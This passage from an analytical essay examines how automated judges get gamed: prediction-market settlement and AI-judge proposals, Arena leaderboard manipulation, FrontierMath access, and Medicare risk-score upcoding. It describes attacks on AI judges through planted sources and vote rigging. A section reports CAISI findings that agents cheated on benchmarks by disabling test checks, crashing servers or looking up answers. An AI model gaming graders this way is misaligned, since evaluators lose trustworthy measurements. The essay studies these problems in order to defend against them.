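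Polymarket also writes the rules and can add a clarification after trading has begun. UMA's voters are supposed to consider the clarification, which the company says cannot change the question's fundamental intent. Two users, William Wood and Thomas Bush, dispute that in a lawsuit described in ReadWrite's *Polymarket lawsuit challenges Bitcoin market resolution rules*. They bet that Strategy, a company that holds Bitcoin, would sell some of it by 31 May 2026. Strategy sold 32 Bitcoin in that period, according to a regulatory filing. According to the complaint, Polymarket then added a clarification requiring public confirmation of the sale by the deadline, and the contract settled as No.

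The plaintiffs say Polymarket controls outcomes even though it uses UMA, because it drafted the rules, posted the clarification and accepted the result. No court has ruled on these claims. Even if they are correct, they amount to capture only if someone with a bet influenced the clarification, which the complaint, as reported, does not allege. In July, Vigna (2026), in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*, reported on a lawsuit alleging more broadly that Polymarket's settlement process is open to manipulation.

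Polymarket announced a rebuilt system in October 2026, with a tentative start for new contracts on 2 November. A component called OracleAggregator can connect to UMA, the price service Chainlink and other sources, according to The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026). This would make UMA easier to replace, but Polymarket has not announced that it will replace it. In the company's November documentation, disputed contracts still go to UMA's voters. Polymarket's changelog, which runs to late November, lists software support for the new system and a proposal window on its new oracle, but no entry confirms that the switch took place.

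The token vote covers a shrinking part of the industry. A team of employees settles the contracts on Polymarket US, the company's American platform, according to PolymarketGuide's *What is an Oracle?*. Kalshi also settles its own. CryptoPotato's *Polymarket Lays Off Employees and Ends Contractor Deals* cites a report that puts trading in the third quarter of 2026 at $17.3 billion on Polymarket US and $17.1 billion on the international platform, out of $194.1 billion for all prediction markets. UMA therefore covers less than 9% of the trading, since Chainlink's prices settle some of the international contracts. Settlement by employees takes the decision away from voters who have bets, but gives it to a few people whom a bettor might try to influence.

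### Fixing the model before trading starts

Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford University, proposes in a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets* that a language model decide instead. The creator of a contract would choose the exact model version and prompt, along with the sources the model may consult, and record these choices on the blockchain before trading opens. Anyone who dislikes them could choose not to trade. After the event, the model would run with that prompt, consult those sources and give the verdict that determines who gets paid.

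The model owns no UMA tokens, has no bet and cannot take a bribe. Nobody can add a clarification after the event, as allegedly happened in the Strategy case. Hall also points out that the problem is older than crypto. Credit default swaps are contracts that pay out when a borrower defaults. Committees of major market participants vote on whether a default has occurred, and they have faced similar criticism over conflicts of interest.

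Hall works with the research lab of a16z, a venture capital firm, and advises start-ups and blockchain protocols, so he has professional ties to an industry that could profit from his proposal. He is frank about its weaknesses. A model may misread an article or invent a fact. Bettors may plant stories in the sources it reads, which is expensive with a major newspaper but perhaps feasible with a small one, so he recommends using several sources. Someone with enough money might corrupt the model's training data long in advance. And if every contract uses a different model and prompt, traders will struggle to compare contracts, and trading will split into many small markets.

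He responds to the first weakness by arguing that traders can allow for a model's known errors when they set prices, so being predictable matters more than being perfect. This conflicts with his objection to the current system, which is that unreliable settlement makes prices reflect both the event's probability and traders' guesses about the ruling. Prices that allow for a model's errors would have the same defect.

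Fixed rules can also produce a wrong result without any manipulation. Hall describes a contract on when a US government shutdown would end, which relied on a federal agency's website. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the agency didn't update its page until the 13th, and traders who had correctly bet on the 12th lost. A model that had to follow the website would have made the same mistake. If it could also weigh other evidence, it might have avoided the mistake, but traders would have found its verdict harder to predict.

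Publishing the model and prompt helps manipulators as well as honest traders. Many of the laboratory attacks on judges relied on repeated trials, and a bettor who has the model and prompt can run as many trials as he likes before planting a text where the model will read it. These trials would cost almost nothing if the model's weights were public. A closed model would limit them, but the contract would then depend on the model's owner to keep an old version running until the bet ends.

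Hall suggests that platforms start with small contracts, settle on a few standard combinations of model and prompt, and let people decide what to do when a model is obviously wrong. Standard combinations would make prices easier to compare, but one successful trick would then work on many contracts. The people allowed to correct obvious errors could also overturn correct verdicts, so bettors would have a reason to influence them.

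### Making the AI's answer harder to overturn

Gensyn addresses this last problem by keeping the token vote as a second stage but changing the share of votes needed to overrule the first answer. Its essay includes a mathematical argument that a neutral first answer makes a higher threshold safer.

An AI answers first and is wrong with probability *ε*. Token holders can overturn its answer with at least a share *α* of the votes. An attacker controls some of the votes and wants the false answer to win, while everyone else votes for the truth. If the AI is right, the attacker needs a share of at least *α* to overturn its answer. If the AI is wrong, the attacker needs only a share just above 1 − *α* to block the correction.

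Gensyn treats an attack as easier the fewer votes it needs, and scores its ease as one minus the required share. It multiplies each score by the probability of the situation in which that attack is possible. The larger of the two products is the system's vulnerability:

*δ* = max{(1 − *ε*)(1 − *α*), *εα*}

Raising *α* lowers the first term and raises the second, so the best threshold makes them equal. Setting (1 − *ε*)(1 − *α*) = *εα* gives *α* = 1 − *ε*, and the vulnerability is then *ε*(1 − *ε*). For an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, overturning its answer should take 95% of the votes, and the vulnerability is 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75%.

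The result requires a neutral first answer, meaning one that can depend on the truth and the state of the world but not on who has bet what. A proposer with a bet does not meet this condition. The designer must then plan for the error rate that most favors the attacker, and the vulnerability becomes the larger of *α* and 1 − *α*. This is lowest, at 50%, when the threshold is 50%. Gensyn concludes that UMA's simple majority is the best rule for a system in which a bettor can give the first answer.

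The table shows what an attacker could achieve under Gensyn's assumptions in a yes-or-no contract decided by an AI that is wrong 5% of the time. The 4.75% figure is not the chance that an attack succeeds.

| Attacker's share of the votes | False answer wins if overturning takes 50% | False answer wins if overturning takes 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | Never | Never |
| 8% | Never | Whenever the AI is wrong |
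| 60% | Always | Whenever the AI is wrong |
| 96% | Always | Always |

The higher threshold protects the contract from someone who controls most of the votes, but it lets a much smaller holder block the correction of an error. If the ten largest wallets cast more than half of the votes, they average over 5% each, which is enough to block a correction. UMA.rocks, with its 8%, could do it alone. Honest voters would have to be almost unanimous to correct an error. Even the 87% majority in the Hezbollah dispute could not have overturned an AI's answer under this rule, so in practice the AI's answer would nearly always stand.

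The assumption that everyone else votes for the truth is also doubtful. If it held, a holder with 30% of the votes could never force a false answer under the present majority rule. Yet in Gensyn's own main example, a holder with a little over a quarter of the tokens forced one. Either few others voted or some of them did not vote for the truth.

The designer must also know *ε* in advance, and falsified sources can change it. Gensyn's definition of neutrality takes the state of the world as given, including whatever evidence is online, so a model can satisfy it even while bettors are planting false stories for it to find. Suppose the designer sets the threshold at 95% because the model is normally wrong 5% of the time, and then a planted story makes it wrong on one contract. The bettor who planted the story needs just over 5% of the votes to keep the false verdict in place. Gensyn acknowledges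 that robust data sources are essential but leaves the full treatment for later work.

Gensyn extends the model in two ways. The first covers contracts with several possible outcomes, where an attacker who has committed to one wrong answer in advance profits only from errors that favour it. If there are five outcomes and the AI spreads a 5% error rate evenly over the four wrong ones, the vulnerability falls to about 1.2%. Gensyn warns that language models rarely spread their errors so evenly, and that a bettor can learn the pattern. The second extension adjusts the threshold to the AI's stated confidence in each answer. This works only if the stated confidence matches the actual error rate and bettors cannot influence it.

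### How often models reach the right answer

Gensyn's 5% is only an illustration, but Kota measured error rates on real contracts in a Yale University thesis. The test used 1,189 questions from Kalshi markets that closed in or after May 2025. Three models received the same search results, with up to ten sources per question, and answered Yes or No with a confidence score. Two were DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B. The third is GPT-5 Nano in the text of the thesis but GPT-4o in its tables.

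| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Single models | 81.24% to 82.42% |
| Majority of three models | 82.93% |
| Votes weighted by confidence | 83.43% |
| Vote after the models had read each other's reasoning | 76.11% |

A program that always answered No would have been right 59% of the time. The weighted vote beat the best single model by only a percentage point, or about a dozen questions, because the models tended to get the same ones wrong. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time.

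Letting the models debate made them less accurate than having them vote independently. Kota attributes this to correct models changing their answers in response to confident but wrong ones. Of the questions that both methods attempted, the independent vote got 117 right that the debate got wrong, while the reverse happened 37 times. A platform that let bettors submit arguments to the model would probably face the same problem from more determined debaters.

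The weighted vote was wrong 16.57% of the time. With that error rate, Gensyn's formula gives a best threshold of about 83% and a vulnerability of about 14%, almost three times the value in the essay's example. The vote's accuracy varied by subject, from 92.9% on sports questions to 79.4% on politics and 58.0% on companies. For companies, the vulnerability would be about 24%, close to 25%, the maximum of *ε*(1 − *ε*).

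Kota's most useful result is that the three models were right on 97.87% of the questions where they all agreed with high confidence, which made up 47% of the total. If a platform used the AI only for such questions, the formula would give a vulnerability of about 2%. The overall result implies that the models got only about 71% of the remaining questions right, and Kota recommends sending those to people. The 97.87% may be a little too high, because Kota measured it on the same questions used to decide where to divide the two groups.

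Proposers on UMA's first approved list needed an accuracy record of over 95%. Because proposers can skip difficult questions, that record should be compared with the models' 97.87% rather than their overall 83.43%. An AI could therefore plausibly replace the proposer for the easy half of the contracts. But few people dispute easy contracts, so this would do little about the votes that caused the trouble.

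The test is limited evidence of how a working system would perform. Kota treated Kalshi's rulings as the correct answers, but those could contain errors. Many questions were variants of one another, although accuracy barely changed (to 81.9%) when Kota counted each of the 703 distinct markets once. The models were also modest by late-2026 standards. A newer model would probably reason better, but it could not make up for search results that lack the answer.

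### Agreement with UMA

Wen and colleagues tested models on contracts that people had disputed. They collected data on 140,582 Polymarket events in October 2025, found 558 with a dispute and kept the 259 that had reached a final result. Five models with web access answered each question three times, and the majority answer counted.

DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with UMA's final result in 89.58% of cases, Qwen Max in 89.19% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 88.03%. GPT-4o agreed in 78.38%, and a version of it built for web search in 71.43%. The best models were also consistent, with Qwen Max giving the same answer in all three runs on 96% of the contracts. Consistency matters for Hall's proposal because a single run would decide who gets paid.

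The study treats UMA's result as correct, so if token holders with bets had captured a vote, it would reward models for repeating the false verdict and penalize them for giving the true answer. DeepSeek disagreed with UMA on 27 contracts, and the study cannot show which was right. Those contracts would be a good place to look for captured votes if independent experts reviewed them without knowing either verdict.

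The comparison may also include contracts that never went to a vote. Wen and colleagues kept every settled contract with at least one dispute, but under Polymarket's procedure a vote takes place only after a second dispute. If nobody disputes the second proposed result, it becomes final. Contracts settled this way are probably easier to decide than those that token holders vote on.

It is also unclear what the models had read. The researchers told them to use only information from before UMA's decision, but a model could still find a later page that reported the result. Kota used a search tool that filtered sources by publication date, which is a stronger safeguard.

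Neither study tested an attack, such as a planted story or an instruction hidden in a web page, and nobody had money on the verdict. The error rates therefore show how often models are wrong when nobody is trying to mislead them, but the contracts that most need protection are those with enough money at stake for somebody to change what the model reads. A more relevant test would pay a group of people to make the model give a false answer, let them practise with the published prompt, and measure how much the error rate rises.

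## AI companies and the leaderboards that rank their models

AI developers compete for places on public leaderboards, which rank models by how well they answer questions or complete tasks. The best known is Arena, which began as Chatbot Arena at the University of California, Berkeley, and was later called LMArena. Visitors vote on which of two anonymous answers is better, and software calculates each model's rating from the votes. Arena is an automated judging system because no person decides the rankings, even though they are based on human opinion.

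A high rank brings publicity and, less directly, money. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite Arena rankings when they launch models. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by its scores. Neither source estimates how much one place in the ranking is worth, and investors also look at revenue and other tests. The gain *G* in the condition *pG* − *c* > *qL* is therefore uncertain. But most of the practices described below cost little compared with training a model, and several broke no rule, so even a modest gain could make them worthwhile.

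### How votes become ratings

A visitor types a question, two models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie before learning which models wrote them. Ranking models by their share of wins would be unfair, because some would meet weaker opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives every model a rating. On a scale borrowed from chess, a model that leads its opponent by *d* points should win with probability

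*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 17 points to winning 52.4%. The software finds the ratings that best fit all the votes together. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a vote can therefore shift the rating of a model that wasn't in the comparison.

### Private entries

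Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena.

Singh and colleagues found that Arena let developers enter several unreleased versions of a model under code names, see how each one scored, and publish only the result they liked. Meta had 27 such versions on the main board in March 2025, just before it released its Llama 4 models, and 16 more on a separate board for models that process images. Google had 10 on the main board between January and March. Academic laboratories had none, which made Singh's team suspect that only certain developers knew they could do this.

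Developers also received very different amounts of data. Every comparison sends a visitor's question to two models, and a company that serves its own model can record the questions it receives. The researchers estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) together received 29.7%. On some days a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in 34% of comparisons, while the highest figure for Reka, a small start-up, was 3.3%. Entering more versions also brings in more questions. When Cohere went from one version to three, its share of the questions rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

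To measure the value of the data, the researchers trained a model on different mixtures of Arena conversations and other material. Raising the share of Arena conversations from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on a test called Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena-Hard uses a language model as its judge, and in 2024 a version of the test gave top marks to the same answer repeated for every question, so the gain may partly reflect that judge's biases. Arena objects that the test contains no human votes. Singh and colleagues reply in effect that the test's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for one trained on Arena data.

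### Picking the best of many

A developer can gain from private entries even if all are equally good. Each measured rating differs from the true one by chance, because it depends on which visitors voted and what they asked. A developer who publishes only the highest of several ratings will usually publish one that is above the true rating.

The size of this effect depends on the standard error, the typical distance between a measured rating and the true one. In an even match, one rating point changes the chance of winning by about 0.144 percentage points. After *n* votes, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is 50/√*n* percentage points, or about 347/√*n* rating points. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000. The calculation ignores ties and any uncertainty about the opponents' ratings.

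The table shows how far the score of the highest-scoring of several equally good entries exceeds its true rating on average, if the errors are independent and normally distributed.

| Private entries | Average excess in standard errors | Points after 1,000 votes each | Points after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
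| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

With 27 entries, the published rating is about two standard errors too high. If each entry has received 1,000 votes, that is 22 points, enough to make a 50% chance of winning look like 53%. A visitor would hardly notice that difference between two chatbots, but it can affect a model's rank on a crowded leaderboard.

Singh and colleagues tested the effect on Arena itself. They entered the same small Cohere model twice without telling the organisers, and the two entries received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

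LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that the confidence intervals of the two identical entries overlap, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise. This is correct, since intervals of about ±21 points imply a standard error of 11, and two identical entries would then differ by 12 points on average. But it does not answer the criticism, because a developer exploits this noise by publishing the higher score.

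LMArena has a stronger case about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* says in its summary of findings that ten private versions raise the best rating by about 100 points, but its main text gives about 50 points for twenty. Both numbers come from a simulation, and LMArena says the researchers chose its spread of ratings arbitrarily. LMArena's own estimate is about 11 points after 50 entries and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table.

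LMArena also says that the excess shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. If a model has a 22-point excess from 1,000 private votes and then collects 2,000 new votes, the excess in the pooled rating falls to about 7 points. But a company announces its rank on launch day, when the excess is largest, and few readers will check again a month later.

Real entries are rarely identical, and LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best version. If the true ratings of 27 versions vary as much as the measurement errors, with a standard deviation of 11 points for each, the best measured rating will be about 31 points above the versions' average, and half of that lead will be real. The company will have found a version that visitors prefer, but the measured rating will overstate how good it is.

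### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025, Meta released a different version of Llama 4 for download from the one Arena visitors had voted for. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on the leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Users noticed that the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the one on Arena.

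LMArena said the experimental version seemed to have been tuned for human approval, and released more than 2,000 comparisons in which its answers were longer and more engaging. Meta had openly labelled the model experimental, but many people assumed the rank applied to the public release. Tuning a model to please voters is gaming if the answers are no better, and would have been even if Meta had released that same version. The difference between the two versions also misled readers, who could not get the one that had earned the rank.

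Collecting fresh votes would not have fixed this. More votes reduce the effect of luck on a rating, but if voters reliably prefer enthusiasm and emojis, the rating will still reflect that preference.

### What Arena changed

LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. But it promised to state explicitly in a future policy that all developers may test several versions, which suggests the old policy had not made this clear.

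Another dispute was mostly about what counts as an open model. LMArena objected that the researchers put open models at 8.8% of the leaderboard, and said the true figure was 40.9%. The paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models with open weights, a total of 38.6%.

By 2026 Arena had adopted some of the changes that Singh and colleagues recommended. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), its policy of 30 April, says the company lists every model it retires from the voting. An undated later version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, contains these rules:

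- If a developer tested a model anonymously, its rating stays marked "preliminary" until the public version has collected enough fresh votes. In 2025 LMArena had planned to do this only when a developer tested more than ten versions at once.
- A developer who wants a rating at launch for a model that is not yet public must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. If it turns out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again.
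- Once Arena starts testing a public model, it will not stop early, and it publishes the result.

The second rule addresses the Llama 4 problem. The third prevents a developer from hiding a bad result for a public model, but the policy still lets developers test several unreleased versions and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues had asked for a ban on withdrawing scores and a published limit on how many versions a developer can test at once, for example three. Arena also still shares conversations from these tests with the developers to help them improve their models.

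### The ranked companies as customers

Arena now earns money from companies that it ranks. In September 2025 it began selling evaluations that show developers and other businesses how models perform with its users. In January 2026 it announced a $150 million investment at a valuation of $1.7 billion, and named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with (LMArena, 2026). *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* (Roof and Drew) also names Microsoft as a customer.

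Arena's annualised revenue rose from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million in June 2026, according to The Next Web. Customers pay by use, so the figure is a projection from recent sales, not a total of committed payments. In October, HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reported a new investment round valuing the company at $3.1 billion.

None of this shows that a customer has bought a better rank, which would be capture. Arena also has a commercial reason to rank models honestly, since an evaluation is worth little if nobody trusts the evaluator. But its largest potential customers are the companies that would lose most from a strict limit on private testing, and they can spend their money elsewhere if they are unhappy. Readers who are unhappy with the leaderboard have few alternatives, and The Next Web reports that the only other start-up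 of this kind closed in March 2026.

Arena publishes its ranking software and part of its data, so outsiders can check the calculation on the votes it releases, but they cannot check the votes it keeps private or see which versions a developer withdrew.

### Rigging the votes

Picking the best of many models exploits honest votes, but an interested party could also cast dishonest ones. Voters aren't told which model wrote each answer, which should in principle prevent this party from knowing which to favour. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang et al., 2025) found that this protection is weak, because models differ so much in their choice of words that a simple classifier could identify a target model's answers with over 95% accuracy. A developer can recognise its own model especially easily because it can collect as many sample answers as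 it likes.

The researchers, some of them at Google, then simulated an attack on a copy of the leaderboard built from past votes. The attacker voted for the target whenever the classifier detected it and otherwise abstained.

| Target model | Change in rank | Dishonest votes | Questions the attacker had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental) | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4th to 1st | 1,880 | 120,000 |
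| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |

The attacker needs far more questions than votes because the target rarely comes up. In the last row, the attacker could vote only about once every 66 questions.

Min and colleagues found a way for attackers to waste fewer votes. Because all the ratings come from one calculation, an attacker can use almost any vote to help the target, the model they want to promote. If the target has often beaten model B, a dishonest vote for B against some third model raises B's rating, which makes the target's earlier wins over B count for more and raises the target's rating too. In simulations on about 1.7 million past votes for 129 models, hundreds of such votes were enough to improve a model's rank. One version of the method requires access to the past votes, but another uses only the published ratings.

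This weakens the most obvious defence, a limit on how often each visitor may vote. With a limit of 100 questions a day, moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth place to first by the simpler method would take about 70 accounts working for a month. One account could cast a few hundred votes by the second method in less than a week.

New models are probably the easiest targets because they have few votes. If a model has won half of 1,000 votes, 100 forged wins raise its rating by about 32 points, compared with less than one point if it has won half of 50,000. Arena may list a model after 1,000 votes, so a short campaign of forged votes around a launch could have a large effect.

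Both teams warned Arena in August and September 2024, months before they published. Arena already discarded votes when an answer revealed the model's name, screened out bots, limited the rate of voting and looked for suspicious users. While working with Huang and colleagues, it began adding a login and a test to tell people from bots. Huang and colleagues conclude that these measures make an attack substantially more expensive. Min and colleagues, who also tested several defences, are less optimistic and call for stronger ones.

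In early 2025, Arena told Huang and colleagues that it knew of no attempt to rig the real leaderboard. There was less to gain from rigging it then. A careful attacker who votes honestly most of the time would also be hard to tell from an ordinary visitor with firm opinions.

### FrontierMath and the company that paid for it

A developer can score higher on a benchmark with fixed questions by seeing the questions in advance. The research organisation Epoch AI tests models on FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, most of them unpublished. Truong, Wang and colleagues cite FrontierMath as an example of a benchmark that OpenAI invested in (*Strategic Evaluation: Incentivizing AI Capability Coverage with Private Benchmarks*, 2026).

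The public learned about this funding only in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced a record FrontierMath score for its model o3. In January 2025 Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, and that Epoch AI should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote them. It said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the material. It also described a holdout set of problems whose solutions OpenAI does not have, which Epoch AI could use to check results independently.

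A company's access to a test does not prove that the company misused it. A company that wants to know how good its models are has a reason to pay for a hard test and keep it out of the training data, because training on it would make the results useless to the company itself. But outsiders could not distinguish an honest high score from an inflated one. Even a developer that kept a promise not to train on the problems could run twenty versions of a model on the test and release the one that scores best, or study what kinds of problem come up and prepare more training material of those kinds.

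A holdout set can show that a model has memorised solutions, since the model would do much worse on problems it had not seen. A small drop in score would be inconclusive. If a model can really solve 25% of such problems, its score on a holdout set of 50 has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so a score of 15% would be only weak evidence that something was wrong. And if the developer has prepared the model for the general type of problem, it will do well on the holdout set too.

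### When the model does the cheating

A developer can also benefit from cheating that nobody at the company planned. Many benchmarks now test agents, which are models that can run programs and sometimes search the internet. Some agents find ways to pass a task without doing it. Hamin and Edelman (2025) describe what the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, found when it searched the records of its past evaluations.

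CAISI distinguishes two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, the model finds information that improperly reveals the answer. In grader gaming, it exploits a flaw in the automated scoring to get a high mark without doing the task as intended. Unlike ordinary gaming, grader gaming can include breaking explicit rules.

| Benchmark | What models did | Kind of cheating | Minimum share of records in which a model succeeded by cheating |
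|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Searched the internet for answers | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | Looked up later versions of the same software | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Switched off checks in the tests | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (exploiting known security flaws) | Crashed the server instead of using the flaw | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

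The first three rates are too low to change many rankings, but the last could easily reorder models with close scores. All four are lower bounds from 2025 or earlier, and CAISI's *Background* describes reasons to expect higher rates elsewhere. Scale AI, which also tests models, found that scores fell by about 15% when it blocked access to a website that hosts many benchmarks. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic gave models versions of common tests that were impossible to pass honestly. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more.

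Suppose two models can each solve 60 of 100 tasks honestly, and one of them also passes five more by exploiting a loophole. The leaderboard will show scores of 65 and 60, and a customer may buy the model that cheats. CAISI points out that undetected cheating effectively penalises models that solve tasks as the evaluator intended.

The developer has money at stake, even though the model does not. It did not have to do anything dishonest to get the extra five points, and it has little reason to look for them, since finding them would lower its score. If somebody else finds them, the company can truthfully say that it never told the model to cheat. Both *c* and *L* in the incentive condition are then close to zero. The motive is reversed on tests that help decide whether a model is released, because a high score for a dangerous ability can be unwelcome.

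CAISI therefore defines cheating by its effect on the measurement, regardless of whether the model broke an explicit rule or should have known better. An evaluator can then cancel a result without accusing anyone.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends first reviewing the records of a model's test runs. People cannot read all of them, so CAISI has several language models flag suspicious ones for human review. It found that these models were more reliable when they were also given the intended solution. CAISI now runs coding tests without internet access and limits security tests to approved websites. It also recommends adding checks that are hidden from the model being tested.

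Rules that are too strict also cause errors. CAISI once told models not to look up any additional information about a security flaw. Human specialists often download the affected program to study it, which CAISI considered reasonable, so a model that obeyed the rule would have seemed less capable than it was. The new instructions allow the download and state that crashing the server counts as a failure.

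### Random questions and what they give away

Even without cheating, a developer can get a misleading score by training a model only for the kinds of task on the test. Truong and colleagues study how an evaluator could prevent this by keeping developers uncertain about what the test will contain. They assume an evaluator who wants what is best for society but does not know every task that matters, whereas Laufer and colleagues considered evaluators with aims of their own.

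Each task *f* gives a model *θ* a score *f*(*θ*), and *μ*(*f*) is how much the task matters in the real world. Society wants the model with the highest weighted total:

*u*(*θ*) = Σ *μ*(*f*) *f*(*θ*)

Suppose an evaluator tests only mathematics and coding, but the developer knows that users also want reliable medical advice. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of its tests, training the model on medicine cannot raise its score, so a developer who cares only about the score won't do it. Truong and colleagues prove that a fixed, published list of tests cannot guarantee the best outcome if it leaves out part of what matters.

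If the evaluator instead draws one task at random from a secret list, the developer has to prepare for everything it believes might be there. It may prepare for medicine even though the evaluator never thought of it. How well this works depends on the developer's beliefs. The loss to society is at most

4 × *B* × *D*

Here *B* is the largest possible difference between two models on any task, and *D* measures, from 0 to 1, how much the tasks the developer expects on the test differ from the tasks that matter. If the developer expects exactly the tasks that matter, in the right proportions, the loss is zero. But no model can fall short by more than *B* anyway, so the formula adds no information once *D* exceeds 0.25. A developer who correctly guesses that the secret list contains only mathematics and coding will again neglect medicine.

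One random task also gives a very noisy score. Averaging over *k* tasks divides the variance by about *k*, which makes rankings more stable but shows the developer more of the test. In the repeated version of the game, the evaluator publishes its *k* tasks after each round, and the developer learns what to expect. After *t* rounds, with *N* tasks in existence, the loss is at most

4 × *B* × *kt* / (*kt* + *N*)

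This guarantee ends when the number of tasks the developer has seen reaches about a third of the number that exist. With 400 possible tasks, that takes about 33 weeks at 4 tasks per week, or about four weeks at 32 per week. The harm does not necessarily follow. In the researchers' simulation, built from 48 AI systems' results on a benchmark called MMLU-Pro, the losses were only thousandths on a scale from 0 to 1.

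Adding new random questions of the same kinds does not stop the leak, because the developer is learning the kinds rather than the individual questions. The evaluator also has to find out what its test is missing, for example from users' complaints, and add it. When the evaluator did this in the simulation, the loss rose at first and later fell. Truong and colleagues say that the worst combination is to publish every task and rarely update the test, and that many benchmarks do both.

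Their formula for the best number of tasks per round is harder to use. If there are 400 possible tasks, the evaluator corrects the test by 10% each round, and task scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, the formula recommends three or four tasks. The resulting score would have a standard error of about 27 percentage points, which is too large to rank models that differ by two or three points. The formula adds the variance to the loss from specialisation without weighting either, but anyone who publishes a leaderboard would give accuracy more weight.

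Arena resembles the random test in some ways, since its visitors write new questions every day and no developer can know them in advance. But it gives developers conversations from private tests, from which they can learn what its visitors tend to ask and like. Arena could reveal less by sharing less, but that would also give developers less help in improving their models.

Randomness can also increase the advantage of submitting many entries and keeping the best score. A test with fewer questions has a larger standard error, and the best of 27 entries is expected to gain about twice the standard error by luck. On a test with a standard error of 27 percentage points, a developer could expect to gain more than 50 points this way, unless the 100% maximum limited the gain. An evaluator who relies on a small secret test therefore also has to limit how many times each developer may take it.

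## Diagnosis codes and the risk score that sets Medicare payments

In Medicare, a computed score directly determines payments, whereas a place on a leaderboard brings an AI company money only indirectly. People on Medicare can stay in the traditional programme, where the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service, or join a private plan through Medicare Advantage. The private plans have about 34.9 million members and receive about $537 billion a year, according to HME News' *MedPAC report recommends increased pay for physicians, increased oversight of Medicare Advantage*.

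The government pays the insurer a fixed amount for each member, however much care that person uses. If the amount were the same for everyone, insurers would make the most money by avoiding sick people. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, therefore pays more for members who are likely to cost more. A formula turns each member's age, sex and diagnoses into a risk score, and no official decides individual cases. Geruso and Layton (2014) point out in *Upcoding or Selection?* that the weakness of such systems is that insurers themselves report the diagnoses that determine their pay.

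### What one diagnosis is worth

CMS sorts diagnosis codes into categories and gives a weight to each category that counts. Adding up a member's weights produces a raw score. CMS divides this by a normalisation factor, which keeps the average score in traditional Medicare at 1, and then takes off 5.9% because private plans tend to report more diagnoses. The factor for 2027 is 1.079, according to CMS's *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026), so

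payment = base × (sum of weights ÷ 1.079) × 0.941

The base depends on the county and the insurer's bid.

A woman aged 65 to 69 who lives at home and is not on Medicaid, the programme for people with low incomes, starts with a weight of 0.330. If the base is a hypothetical $13,000 a year and she has no qualifying diagnosis, her insurer receives about $3,740. If the insurer then reports a condition with a hypothetical weight of 0.2, the payment rises by about $2,270, to $6,010, whether or not she needs treatment for it. An insurer that adds one such diagnosis for each of 10,000 members gains $22.7 million a year.

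Plans that also cover prescription drugs receive a second payment with its own weights. For a member aged 65 or over who lives at home and does not have a low income, the 2027 weight is 0.232 for diabetes without complications and 0.429 for diabetes with complications. CMS scales these weights to an average predicted cost of $2,544.56, so they correspond to about $590 and $1,092 a year before later adjustments, and replacing the first code with the second adds about $500.

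Diagnoses from one year determine the payment for the next, so an insurer must report a lasting condition such as diabetes every year to keep the higher payment. This gives insurers a reason to search members' records for conditions their doctors failed to code.

### Overpayment without a false code

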